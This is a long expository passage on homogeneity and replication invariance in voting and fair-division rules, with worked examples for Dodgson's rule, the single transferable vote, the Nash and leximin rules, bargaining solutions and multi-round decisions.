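The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a simpler homogeneous rule. It elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects the candidate with the smallest total. In the twelve-voter election the totals are 4 for a, b and c and 2 for d, so d wins.

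Tideman's rule ignores how far apart candidates stand on the ballots. McCabe-Dansted gives an 18-voter election in which this makes it disagree with Dodgson's rule. Seven voters submit abcde, 6 submit cdabe and 5 submit bcead. Candidate a's only defeat is by 4 votes, against c, and c's only defeat is by 6 votes, against b, so Tideman's rule elects a. But b stands directly above c on 12 ballots, so c needs only 4 swaps of adjacent candidates to beat everyone. Candidate a needs to overtake c on three ballots, and each reversal takes two swaps because another candidate always stands between them when c is above a. Dodgson's rule elects c with a score of 4, against 5 for b and 6 for a. The rules still disagree when every ballot is copied k times, since c's score is then 3k + 1 and a's is 4k + 2.

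In *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2014) measured how far Tideman's rule can depart from Dodgson's. They rescaled Tideman's scores, without changing the winner, so that no candidate's score falls below their Dodgson score. With m candidates, the rescaled score is at most m(log₂ m + 3) times the Dodgson score. This guarantee is loose, since it allows a factor of 20 with only four candidates.

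Yet no homogeneous rule that scores candidates in this way can do much better when there are many candidates. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the factor must grow at least in proportion to m log m, however much computing time the rule uses. They use the fact that breaking a tie takes a fixed number of swaps. In one of their elections, with 1,024 voters and 2,049 candidates, candidate b has no defeats but ties with 511 rivals, and breaking all these ties takes at least 5,119 swaps. Candidate a needs at most 2 swaps, so electing b would be a poor approximation of Dodgson's rule.

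Copying the ballots reverses the comparison. However many copies there are, b still needs at most 9,216 swaps, because copying preserves ties. All the other candidates have defeats, so their scores grow without limit, and after enough copies only b is a good choice. A homogeneous rule must give the same result for the original election and the copied one, so it chooses badly in at least one of them.

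The picture is better when there are few candidates and many voters. McCabe-Dansted studied Fishburn's repaired score under the name "Dodgson Clone", and compared it with the version of Dodgson's score for which ties are enough. The repaired score is never higher, and it is lower by less than

(m − 1)! × (m − 1) × e,

where (m − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m − 1 and e is about 2.718. This is about 11 swaps for three candidates, 49 for four and 261 for five. The number of voters does not appear, because rounding a fractional solution up to whole ballots costs at most one swap for each kind of ballot and each place moved. The number of kinds of ballot depends only on the number of candidates.

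With five candidates, the two rules therefore agree whenever the Dodgson winner leads by at least 261 swaps. In an electorate of millions, a smaller lead would be very unlikely. With ten candidates, the bound is almost 9 million swaps, which makes it much less useful.

McCabe-Dansted's two other rules stay closer to Dodgson's but are not homogeneous. They also allow split ballots, but they round up the number of votes that a candidate has to gain against each rival. One of them also rounds up the final score. In 43 million simulated elections, it picked a different winner from Dodgson's rule only once.

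An approximation can be close to the true scores and still rank the candidates differently. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra give the example of three candidates with Dodgson scores of 10, 11 and 12. An approximation that is never off by more than a factor of two could score them 18, 16 and 14, which reverses the order.

### Why Kemeny's rule passes

Kemeny's rule also counts swaps, but it is homogeneous. It chooses the ranking that takes the fewest swaps to turn every ballot into, which is also the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences. If a ranking is 20 swaps away from the ballots in P, it is 20k swaps away from the ballots in kP. All the totals grow by the same factor, so the rankings stay in the same order.

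Hadjibeyli and Wilson explain the difference within a general framework. Many rules can be defined by a set of consensus elections, whose outcomes are agreed, and a distance between elections. The rule finds the consensus election nearest to the actual profile and adopts its outcome. The consensus elections are those with a Condorcet winner for Dodgson's rule, and those in which all voters submit the same ranking for Kemeny's rule. Both rules measure distance in swaps.

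They prove that a rule of this kind is homogeneous if it meets three conditions:

- Copying every voter in a consensus election leaves its outcome unchanged.
- The distance between two elections stays the same when every voter in both is copied k times. Swaps per voter meet this condition.
- Every consensus election with kn voters consists of k copies of an election with n voters.

Kemeny's rule meets all three conditions. Fifteen voters who submit the same ranking are three copies of five voters who submit it. Dodgson's rule fails the third condition. Suppose two voters prefer a to b and three prefer b to a. After one swap, a leads by 3 to 2. In three copies of this election, b leads by 9 to 6, and two swaps are enough for a to lead by 8 to 7. No five-voter election produces 8 to 7 when tripled, so the solution with the fewest swaps for 15 voters is not three copies of a solution for five.

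The third condition is very demanding, but Hadjibeyli and Wilson also prove a result that covers more rules. With a suitable distance, a rule is homogeneous if the smallest total change that produces a consensus alters each ballot by an amount that depends only on that ballot and the intended outcome. The Borda count qualifies because it elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps to reach the top of every ballot, and the number of swaps needed on one ballot does not depend on the others. Under Dodgson's rule, a ballot may stay as it is if enough other ballots have already changed, and this dependence introduces the rounding.

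### Committees with groups of equal size

Rounding also affects elections with several seats. Monroe's rule assigns each voter to one member of the committee, in groups as equal in size as possible. A voter's satisfaction is the Borda points their ballot gives to the assigned member, and the committee with the highest total satisfaction wins.

*Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) shows that the rule is not homogeneous, using an example with three voters and two seats. Two voters submit abdc and one submits cbda. The voters must be split into a group of two and a group of one, which fits these ballots. If a represents the first two voters and c the third, everyone has their first choice and the total is 9, so a and c win.

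With six voters, each group must contain three. Four voters now rank a first, so one of them must be assigned to the other member. If that member is c, this voter gets no points and the total is 15. The committee of a and b also totals 15, because a gives three voters 3 points each and b gives the other three 2 points each. The two committees tie, although the committee of a and c was the only winner before.

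Elkind and colleagues prove that copying the electorate does not affect Monroe's rule when the number of seats divides the number of voters. Two copies of the same voter can exchange representatives without changing the total satisfaction, and enough exchanges give each representative the same number of voters within each copy of the electorate. Any committee that does best for the copied electorate therefore also does best for the original voters. This suggests a simple repair for other cases, copying every voter once for each seat before applying the rule.

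The Chamberlin–Courant rule, which uses the same points but lets the groups have any size, is already homogeneous. Each voter is represented by the committee member they rank highest, so copying the ballots multiplies every committee's total by the same number.

### Rounded quotas in the single transferable vote

The single transferable vote is a more familiar method for electing several people. A candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat, and any surplus votes pass to the next choices on the ballots. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and their ballots pass on too. With n voters and k seats, the usual Droop quota is ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

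With 10 voters and two seats, the quota is 4. A candidate with half the first preferences has 5 votes and a surplus of 1, so each of the five ballots transfers at a value of 1/5. With 20 voters, the quota is 7, not 8. The same candidate has 10 votes and a surplus of 3, so each ballot transfers at a value of 3/10.

This can change who wins. Suppose 16 voters fill two seats, with 6 ballots for abc, 1 for acb, 5 for cba and 4 for bca. Candidate a has 7 first preferences and takes the first seat. Most of the surplus goes to b, who starts one vote behind c, so the second seat depends on how large the surplus is:

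| Voters | Quota | Surplus of a | Votes for b after the transfer | Votes for c after the transfer | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 4.86 | 5.14 | a and c |
| 32 | 11 | 3 | 10.57 | 10.43 | a and b |
| 48 | 17 | 4 | 15.43 | 15.57 | a and c |
| 64 | 22 | 6 | 21.14 | 20.86 | a and b |

In each row neither b nor c reaches the quota, so the one with fewer votes drops out and the other takes the seat. Candidate b overtakes c whenever the quota is below 35% of the electorate. The quota is 37.5%, 34.4%, 35.4% and 34.4% in the four rows. With four or more copies it is below 35%, so b always wins.

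With an exact quota of one third of the voters, which is 5.33 votes in the original election, a's surplus is 1.67. After the transfer, b has 5.43 votes and c has 5.24, so a and b win however many times the electorate is replicated. Elkind and colleagues count the single transferable vote as homogeneous only if the quota is not rounded and fractions of ballots can be transferred. Transferring only whole ballots also causes a rounding problem, because the single surplus vote in the 16-voter election has to go entirely to b or entirely to c.

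An encyclopedia entry that lists the single transferable vote as homogeneous without this qualification is therefore correct only for elections with one seat. In those elections, a candidate who reaches the quota has more than half the votes, and the count ends before any surplus matters.

The rounded quota is never more than one vote above the exact one, so rounding matters in a large election only when the count is extremely close, but it can more easily change the result in a small body. Brandt quotes the political scientist Hannu Nurmi's concern that, under a rule that is not homogeneous, a representative assembly's decision can depend on its size as well as on how well it reflects the voters. For example, if the voters in the twelve-voter election are representatives who exactly mirror the rankings of 36 people, Dodgson's rule elects a in the assembly but d among the 36.

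Unlike with a quorum, the absolute number of voters matters here only because ballots come in whole numbers. Nobody can swap two candidates on half a ballot, divide three voters into two equal groups or set a whole-number quota at five and a third votes. The failures do not result from a preference for larger or smaller groups, since copying enlarges every group by the same factor. In the transferable-vote example, the second seat goes from c to b, back to c and then to b again as the electorate grows.

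## How the sum, Nash and leximin rules respond to group size

Dodgson's rule and the single transferable vote fail homogeneity because they count in whole swaps or whole votes. The sum, Nash and leximin rules, which add, multiply and sort utilities without rounding, all satisfy it. To see why, suppose each voter i in P has utility uᵢ(x) for an outcome x, and suppose we copy every voter k times while keeping the available outcomes the same.

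- Sum rule: the total for x becomes k × (u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)). Every outcome's total grows by the same factor, so the largest total stays the largest.
- Nash rule: the product for x becomes (u₁(x) × … × uₙ(x))^k. Raising numbers that are zero or more to the power k keeps them in the same order.
- Leximin rule: each entry in the sorted list of utilities now appears k times. If the lists for two outcomes first differ at position j, the longer lists first differ at position k(j − 1) + 1, and the same two numbers stand there.

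In the earlier example of Cara, Dan and Eve, doubling the voters raises the sums for x, y and z to 38, 32 and 30 and the products to 6,561, 16,384 and 15,625. The lowest utilities are still 1, 4 and 5. Each rule therefore makes the same choice as before.

The argument for the sum rule works for a much larger family. Take any fixed function f and choose the outcome with the largest value of

f(u₁(x)) + … + f(uₙ(x)).

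A rule that chooses the outcome with the largest total of f(u) over all voters, where u is a voter's utility, is homogeneous because copying every voter k times multiplies each outcome's total by k. The sum rule uses f(u) = u. The Nash rule maximizes the product of utilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so it uses f(u) = log u, with log 0 counted as minus infinity. Leximin needs its own proof because no fixed f reproduces it for electorates of every size, since a loss to the worst-off person would have to outweigh gains to any number of others.

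The family also contains bad rules, so homogeneity isn't enough to single out a fair one. With f(u) = −u, for example, the rule is homogeneous but picks the outcome with the smallest total utility.

Replication invariance excludes some reasonable-looking compromises. Suppose a rule scores each outcome by its total utility plus five times its lowest utility. In the example, x scores 24, y scores 36 and z scores 40, so z wins. With k copies of every voter, the scores are 19k + 5, 16k + 20 and 15k + 25. All three outcomes tie at k = 5, and x wins from k = 6 on. Copying multiplies the total but leaves the lowest utility unchanged, so the worst-off voters have less influence on the result as the electorate grows. Using the average utility instead of the total would fix this.

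### Copying only one group

The three rules differ much more when only some of the voters have twins. Airiau, Aziz and colleagues (2023), in *Portioning using ordinal preferences*, study how to divide a budget among projects that can absorb any fraction of it. In their simplest case there are two projects, a and b. Of the n voters, q prefer a and the other n − q prefer b. A voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to their preferred project, so if a receives a share r, its supporters have utility r and b's supporters have 1 − r.

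The sum of utilities is qr + (n − q)(1 − r). This is a straight line in r, so it is highest at one end, and the larger group's project gets everything. (If the groups are equal in size, all divisions tie.) Leximin maximises the smaller of r and 1 − r, which gives each project half as long as both have a supporter. The Nash rule maximises

r^q × (1 − r)^(n − q).

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives q/r = (n − q)/(1 − r), and hence r = q/n.

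| Supporters of a and b | Change | Share of a, sum rule | Share of a, Nash rule | Share of a, leximin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | none | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 and 2 | everyone doubled | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 and 1 | only a's supporters doubled | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Doubling the number of supporters of both projects doesn't change how any of the rules splits the budget. Doubling only a's supporters changes the split only under the Nash rule. The sum rule changes its split when the majority changes. If b's supporters increase from one to three while a keeps two, the sum rule moves the entire budget from a to b, the Nash rule raises b's share from 33% to 60%, and leximin still gives each project half.

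These differences depend on the budget being divisible. Suppose the voters must fund either a or b outright, with two supporters for a and one for b. Choosing a gives utilities of 0, 1 and 1, while choosing b gives 0, 0 and 1. Both products are zero, so a and b tie under the Nash rule. The lowest utilities are also equal, so leximin compares the second-lowest and chooses a. If b had three supporters instead of one, leximin would choose b, so in this case leximin is the same as majority rule.

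### Should a rule ignore numbers?

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study how to divide budgets and time when each voter approves some of the outcomes and a voter's utility is the total share that goes to those outcomes. Under leximin, an additional vote changes nothing if somebody with the same preferences already votes, a property they call clone invariance. They argue that this holds because repeating one voter's utility never affects how leximin compares two outcomes. That is too general. If projects a and b have one supporter each and only one can be chosen, leximin ties them, but a second supporter of a breaks the tie.

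The property does hold for divisible budgets. At the leximin division, nobody can gain unless someone no better off than them loses. Otherwise, a small enough move towards another division would help someone without hurting anyone at or below their level, and the result would rank higher under leximin. This condition determines everyone's utility, and it depends on which preferences are present but not on how many people hold them.

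In an example from Airiau and colleagues, this protects a dissenter. Five employees decide how to divide a donation among charities a, b, c, d and e. Frances, George and Helena rank them abcde, Ingrid ranks them ebcda and John ranks them caedb. A charity is worth 4 points to an employee who ranks it first, 3 to one who ranks it second, and so on down to 0. An employee's utility is the average of these points, weighted by the money each charity gets.

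The sum rule gives everything to a, which leaves Ingrid with nothing. Leximin gives 40% to b and 60% to c, so each employee has a utility of 2.4. The Nash rule gives about 46% to a and divides the rest between b and c. If three more employees with the ranking abcde join the company, the Nash rule raises a's share to about 68%, while leximin still gives nothing to a. Airiau and colleagues think that either response may be appropriate, depending on the context.

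Ignoring numbers makes sense when each person needs something from the outcome, as in Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin's example of a club that has to offer important training to all its members. It is harder to accept when 99 people want a library, one wants a tennis court, and leximin gives each project half of the money. All 100 people then have the same utility, 0.5, which a defender of leximin can cite in its favor. The Nash rule gives 0.99 to 99 of them and 0.01 to the other, so choosing leximin instead lowers the utility of 99 people by 0.49 each to raise one person's by the same amount.

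A further, practical objection is that if a single ballot represents the whole library group, the other 98 have no reason to vote. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin worry that people would stay at home and the vote would then misrepresent opinion. They propose strict participation, which requires voting to make a person strictly better off unless they would have been fully satisfied anyway. The Nash rule meets this condition. Leximin does not, although it never makes anyone worse off for voting.

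### Protection against people who vote twice

Leximin's insensitivity to group size is useful when nobody can check who is voting. Suppose the two extra supporters of b in the example above are really the first supporter voting two more times. This person gains from the extra votes under the sum and Nash rules, but not under leximin. In an online poll, preventing that gain may matter more than rewarding large groups.

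*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) defines a rule as false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra copies of their own ballot under other names. Most of the literature uses the term for the stronger condition that a voter also can't gain by adding ballots that differ from their own. The idea comes from 2004 work by Yokoo and colleagues on allocating objects to people who pay for them.

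Bonifacio and Fioravanti combine the weaker condition with participation, meaning that voting never harms the voter. They consider rules that choose a single winner from strict rankings. Suppose such a rule elects x, and elects y after a twin of voter i joins. False-name-proofness implies that i likes x at least as much as y, since otherwise i would gain by casting the twin's ballot too. Participation implies that the twin likes y at least as much as x. The two voters have the same strict ranking, so x and y must be the same.

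An extra copy of any ballot already present therefore changes nothing. Adding copies one at a time shows that the rule is homogeneous and that it also ignores the duplication of only some ballots. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no such rule can treat all the candidates equally. With two candidates and one supporter for each, the rule has to favour one of them by name, and adding supporters for the other never reverses this.

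Leximin avoids the problem in the budget example because it can give each project half. Randomisation can also avoid it, but only with a narrow set of rules. Conitzer showed in 2008 that a random rule must take the following form if it treats voters and candidates equally, satisfies participation and meets the stronger version of false-name-proofness. With some fixed probability, it picks a candidate at random. Otherwise it draws two candidates at random and elects the one whom every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree, even if they split 99 to 1.

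Leximin does not meet the stronger version. In an example from *Fair mixing*, one voter approves a and b, another approves only b and a third approves only c. Leximin gives half the budget to b and half to c, so the voter who approves a and b has utility 1/2. If this voter pretends to approve only a, leximin gives each outcome a third of the budget, and the voter's true utility rises to 2/3. Although voters cannot gain under leximin by adding exact copies of their ballots, this voter can also reach 2/3 by keeping the honest ballot and adding a fake one that approves only a.

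A voting rule that uses only the ballots can't remove this conflict, because it must treat 99 identical ballots the same way whether they come from 99 people or from one person with 99 accounts. Giving weight to large groups without giving it to duplicate accounts requires an identity check outside the rule.

### What the Nash rule guarantees to groups

In the two-project example, a group with 20% of the voters controls 20% of the budget under the Nash rule. This extends to groups whose members agree only in part. For approval ballots, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove two guarantees for any group S of s voters out of n:

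- Average fair share: if there is an outcome that everyone in S approves, the average utility in S is at least s/n.
- Core fair share: the members of S can't take a fraction s/n of the budget, spend it as they like and leave the rest unspent in a way that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off.

Both follow from one inequality. Let Uᵢ* be voter i's utility under the Nash rule and Uᵢ the utility under any other division. Moving slightly from the Nash division towards the other one can't increase the product, so the logarithm of the product can't rise either. This gives

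U₁/U₁* + … + Uₙ/Uₙ* ≤ n.

Suppose S could do better with its own fraction of the budget. If the group spent the whole budget in the same proportions, each member's utility would be at least n/s times what the Nash rule gives them, and at least one member's would be strictly more than that. The s ratios for the group would add up to more than s × n/s = n, which contradicts the inequality.

Average fair share follows when the other division puts everything on the outcome that all members of S approve. Each member then has utility 1 under that division, so the values of 1/Uᵢ* in the group add up to at most n. The average of the reciprocals is never below the reciprocal of the average, so if the average of Uᵢ* in the group were below s/n, these values would add up to more than n.

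The guarantees are not equivalent. Suppose four voters approve {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {c}. A division with 35% for a, 35% for b and 30% for c satisfies average fair share. But the first three voters, with their three quarters of the budget, could put 37.5% on a and 37.5% on b, and all of them would be better off. The Nash rule chooses these shares for a and b and leaves 25% for c. Leximin gives each outcome a third, so the same three voters could again all do better with their share of the budget.

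Airiau and colleagues prove that when voters submit rankings instead, Nash rules that convert ranks into points have a similar but weaker guarantee. It rules out a group's objection only if every member would prefer the alternative under all utilities that fit their ranking.

The conditional utilitarian rule also gives groups influence in proportion to their size. Each voter controls 1/n of the budget, and the rule spends that share on whichever of the voter's approved outcomes have the most approvals overall. A group with identical preferences and 10% of the votes gets a utility of at least 10%, and nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Unlike the Nash rule, however, this rule can choose a division when another would be better for everyone. Voters can sometimes gain by lying under the Nash rule, and Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin construct an example with 860 voters in which someone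 does so by claiming to approve an additional outcome.

### Head counts as bargaining weights

The Nash rule comes from the theory of bargaining between two parties, where copying has a second use. In a bargaining problem, the parties choose a pair of utilities (x₁, x₂) from a set of possibilities, and they receive (d₁, d₂) if they fail to agree. John Nash's solution maximises (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂). A weighted version, which Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe as widely used in economics, maximises

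(x₁ − d₁)^α × (x₂ − d₂)^(1 − α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A higher α favours the first party.

Nash derived the unweighted solution from four axioms. The parties should not pass up an outcome that is better for both, the scales and zero points of their utilities should not matter, removing options they did not choose should not change the outcome, and the solution should treat them symmetrically. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped symmetry and proved that the solutions satisfying the other three axioms are exactly those that result from copying the parties and applying the symmetric solution.

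The product shows how this works. Suppose the first party consists of p people and the second of q people, and everyone within a party receives the same utility. The symmetric solution for all p + q people maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^p × (x₂ − d₂)^q.

Taking the (p + q)th root does not change which pair is best, so this is the weighted solution with α = p/(p + q). Two people against one gives a weight of 2/3. The budget example is the special case where x₁ + x₂ = 1 and both parties get nothing without an agreement. Copying everyone k times turns the exponents into kp and kq, which leaves α unchanged. (Whole head counts only produce fractions, but they can come as close as needed to any other weight.)

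Kalai's result lets us read the weights as relative group sizes. A bargainer with a weight of 2/3 does as well as a group of two that faces a single opponent. The result also shows why a party may want to pose as several people. According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), a player can often get more under the Nash solution by formally splitting into two agents. In this literature, "replication invariance" can mean that such a split makes no difference. This condition covers duplicating only some of the agents, and it is much stronger than homogeneity.

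Whether a solution passes that stronger test depends on what the copies share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. In the two-project budget, everyone's maximum is 1, so each project gets half however many supporters it has. Now suppose three people divide a dollar for private use, and two of them are copies of one original player. Each could get at most a dollar, so each gets a third, and the copies together get two thirds. Leximin gives the same division if utility is money. Its result is therefore unaffected by group size only when the copies enjoy the same spending together, and private goods need separate treatment.

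In *Replication invariance on NTU games*, Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001) call the two kinds of copying non-conflictual and conflictual, and extend them to games where smaller coalitions can also act on their own.

Intermediate responses to group size are also possible. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) derive a family of solutions that give a group of c people bargaining power proportional to c^α, for a constant α ≥ 0. This α is an exponent on group size, not the weight in the formula above. If budget shares are proportional to bargaining power, four people facing one get half the budget with α = 0, two thirds with α = 1/2 and four fifths with α = 1. Copying everyone k times multiplies each group's power by k^α, so the shares stay the same for every α. Homogeneity therefore allows solutions that ignore group size (α = 0), give groups power in proportion to their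 size (α = 1), or fall anywhere between, as well as solutions that favor large groups more than proportionally (α > 1).

Treating a group as a single bargainer can hurt its members. If three people split a dollar equally, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as one party and the parties split equally, the two share half the dollar and get a quarter each. Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, apply Nash's method both between groups and within them, and find that a person can do worse as a member of a group than alone.

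### Merging electorates that are not copies

Homogeneity covers only the merger of an electorate with copies of itself. A city that combines different districts needs more. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, define three versions of population consistency for budgets with approval ballots:

- Weak: if two separate electorates produce the same division, the merged electorate produces it too.
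- Strong: each candidate's share in the merged electorate lies between its shares in the separate ones.
- Ranked: the same limits apply, but only as far down as the two electorates rank the candidates in the same order by share. If both give a the largest share, the limits apply to a. If they also agree on who comes second, the limits apply to that candidate, and so on.

The Nash rule satisfies weak population consistency. If a division maximises the product of utilities in each of two electorates, it also maximises the product over the combined electorate. For an anonymous rule, weak population consistency implies homogeneity, because we can merge P with copies of itself. Reinforcement implies homogeneity in the same way for rules that choose sets of winners. Homogeneity does not imply weak population consistency, however. The conditional utilitarian rule is homogeneous, because copying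 multiplies every approval count by the same factor, but it violates even weak population consistency.

The Nash rule fails the ranked version. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues give an example with two districts:

| Approved candidates | Voters in district 1 | Voters in district 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 1 |
| a and b | 3 | 2 |
| a and c | 0 | 4 |
| b and c | 2 | 0 |

| Candidate | Share in district 1 | Share in district 2 | Share after merging |
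|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 60.8% | 55.8% |
| b | 0% | 15.7% | 13.7% |
| c | 40% | 23.5% | 30.5% |

Both districts put a first, c second and b third, yet after the merger a gets less than it did in either district. In district 1, b is exactly at the threshold for receiving money, since a small shift from a or c to b would at first leave the product unchanged. The merger adds a voter who approves only b, so b must receive some money. That money also benefits the voters who approve both a and b, which weakens their claim to further spending on a.

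The effect can be much larger. In another example, b gets nothing in an electorate of 198 voters and nothing in one of 202, but it gets 32% of the budget when the two merge.

A sports club with the largest share in both districts could reasonably ask the city council why a joint vote gave it less. But no rule can satisfy both strong consistency and the requirement that a candidate gets the entire budget if it is the only one everyone approves. Suppose four voters approve {a, b}, {a, d}, {c, b} and {c, d}. If we pair the first two voters and the last two, everyone in one group approves a and everyone in the other approves c. So b and d get nothing in either group, and by strong consistency they get nothing in the merged electorate. Pairing the first voter with the third and the second with the fourth rules out a and c in the same way, so no candidate can receive any money.

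The ranked version avoids this contradiction, and Aziz, Lederer and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies that version, the maximum payment rule. Each voter starts with 1/n of the budget. The candidate with the most approvals among voters who still have money receives all the money held by the voters who approve it. The rule repeats this step until no money is left. In the example, a gets 60% in district 1, 78% in district 2 and 68% after the merger.

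The rule guarantees a group with a commonly approved candidate at least half of the average utility that the Nash rule guarantees. It can also choose a division even when another would make everyone better off. A council that wants districts to see how their results carry over to the city may accept that loss, while one that cares more about groups' claims has reason to keep the Nash rule.

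## Copying voters across a sequence of rounds

Friends who want to eat together cannot split a dinner between two restaurants the way a council can split a budget between two groups. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, gives the example of five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian food. If they take a majority vote each week, they always eat French, but over five weeks they could have three French dinners and two Indian ones.

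To extend homogeneity to such cases, let a profile P contain each voter's ballots, or utility functions, for all T rounds. An outcome is a sequence of T decisions, and F(P) is the set of sequences that the rule may choose. The profile kP contains k copies of each voter in P, all with that voter's ballots in every round. Homogeneity again requires that F(kP) = F(P) for every P and k.

There seems to be no published statement of this axiom for rounds. The definition adapts Smith's axiom for single votes by replacing candidates with whole sequences.

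An offline rule sees the ballots of all rounds before choosing, so we can compare F(P) and F(kP) directly. An online rule decides each round knowing only the past and present, and testing it one round at a time is more informative. Given the same earlier ballots and decisions, it should have the same possible choices with and without the copies. If this holds in every round, the rule can also produce the same sequences of decisions.

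### Copying the rounds instead

Copying the voters is different from repeating the decisions. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Conitzer and Zahedi consider two voters and three options. Option x gives the voters utilities of 3 and 0, y gives them 0 and 3, and z gives them 1 each. The table shows what can happen in one round, and in two rounds with the same options.

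| Decisions | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x and y, in either order | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| x and z, in either order | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| z twice | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The Nash rule and leximin both choose z for a single round, but over two rounds they alternate between x and y. Doubling the voters does not change either rule's choices. The Nash products for one round are still 0, 0 and 1, and those for the last three rows become 81, 16 and 16.

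A second round makes it possible to give both voters 3, which no single decision could do, so the change between one round and two is not a defect. Copying the voters, by contrast, adds no new sequences. Freeman and colleagues use the example to show that maximising the product separately in every round would select z each time, although both voters would be better off taking turns.

### Rules that see all the rounds

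The offline sum, Nash and leximin rules add up each voter's utility over all rounds and compare sequences by these totals. We can therefore treat each sequence as one outcome, and a voter's total as their utility for it. A copy of a voter casts the same ballots as the original in every round, so it has the same total for every sequence. The proofs for a single decision then apply, so all three rules are homogeneous.

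The Nash rule needs an extra clause when every sequence gives somebody zero utility, which is common when there are few rounds. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) first maximises the number of people with positive utility, then maximises the product of those people's utilities. This version is also homogeneous, because copying every voter k times multiplies the number of people with positive utility by k for every sequence and raises the product of their utilities to the power k.

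### Greedy Nash and Proportional Fair

A group cannot use the offline Nash rule unless it knows in advance what it will have to decide in later rounds. Freeman and colleagues study two online substitutes. Let Uᵢ be voter i's accrued utility, the total from earlier rounds, and let vᵢ(x) be voter i's value for option x in the current round.

- Greedy Nash chooses the option with the largest product of accrued utilities at the end of the round, (U₁ + v₁(x)) × … × (Uₙ + vₙ(x)).
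- Proportional Fair chooses the option with the largest sum of relative gains, v₁(x)/U₁ + … + vₙ(x)/Uₙ.

In their example, voter 1 has accrued 1 and voter 2 has accrued 3. Option a is worth 2 to voter 1 and 3 to voter 2, while option b is worth 3 to voter 1 and 1 to voter 2.

| Option | Greedy Nash, two voters | Greedy Nash, doubled | Proportional Fair, two voters | Proportional Fair, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
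| a | 3 × 6 = 18 | 324 | 2 + 3/3 = 3 | 6 |
| b | 4 × 4 = 16 | 256 | 3 + 1/3 = 10/3 | 20/3 |

Greedy Nash chooses a and Proportional Fair chooses b, both before and after the doubling. More generally, replacing each voter with k copies changes neither rule's choice, as long as every voter has accrued some utility. Copies of a voter have the same accrued utility, so the replacement raises greedy Nash's products to the power k and multiplies Proportional Fair's sums by k. Neither change affects the choice, so each copy gains the same utility as the original, and the argument applies again in the next round.

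To see why the two rules disagree, divide the greedy product by U₁ × U₂, which gives

(1 + v₁/U₁)(1 + v₂/U₂) = 1 + v₁/U₁ + v₂/U₂ + (v₁/U₁)(v₂/U₂).

Proportional Fair leaves out the last term, which is 2 for a and 1 for b. This term matters less when the gains from a single round are small compared with what people already have, so the rules tend to pick the same alternative after many rounds.

Adding a twin only for voter 2 changes the proportions, and this changes the outcome under Proportional Fair. Option a now scores 4 and b scores 11/3, so a wins.

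Copies must also have the same history as the original voters. Suppose a copy of each of the two voters joins only in the current round, with nothing accrued. Proportional Fair gives absolute priority to people with nothing, so the copies alone determine the outcome. Depending on how the rule weighs one copy against the other, it may choose a, although it chose b before they joined. This does not violate homogeneity, because the copies have the originals' current ballots but not their history.

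### Splitting one person into several

Freeman and colleagues also have an axiom, easily confused with homogeneity, about replacing each voter with a group of new voters. It applies when all voters have the same positive accrued utility and all values are whole numbers. For each unit of value the original voter assigns to an option, the group has one voter who values only that option, at 1, and starts with the original voter's accrued utility. For example, four voters who value only a and two who value only b replace a voter who values a at 4 and b at 2. The axiom requires the choice to stay the same after the replacement.

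Proportional Fair satisfies this axiom because it only adds up values, and the split leaves each option's total unchanged. Greedy Nash violates it. Suppose the voter just described faces one other voter, who values a at 0 and b at 1, and both have accrued 1. The product of accrued utilities would be 5 × 1 = 5 after choosing a and 3 × 2 = 6 after choosing b, so greedy Nash chooses b. After the split, four voters want a and three want b. Choosing a would double the accrued utility of the four, giving a product of 16, and choosing b would double that of the three, giving 8, so greedy Nash switches to a.

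Greedy Nash is therefore homogeneous but fails the splitting axiom. Homogeneity involves making the same number of copies of each person, with ballots unchanged. The splitting axiom involves replacing people with different numbers of others, and it equates one person's gain of 4 with gains of 1 for four people. Someone who thinks a large gain to one person should count for less than the same total spread over several people has reason to reject the splitting axiom, but not homogeneity.

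The splitting axiom is one of four that Freeman and colleagues use to characterise Proportional Fair. Another allows us to rescale any voter's utilities. A third requires the option with the most supporters to win when every voter is single-minded and has accrued the same positive utility. If every voter has accrued some utility, these three axioms determine the choice. We rescale until all accrued utilities are equal, split every voter and count supporters. The result is Proportional Fair, so any rule that satisfies the three axioms is homogeneous in these cases. The fourth axiom gives priority to voters who have accrued nothing.

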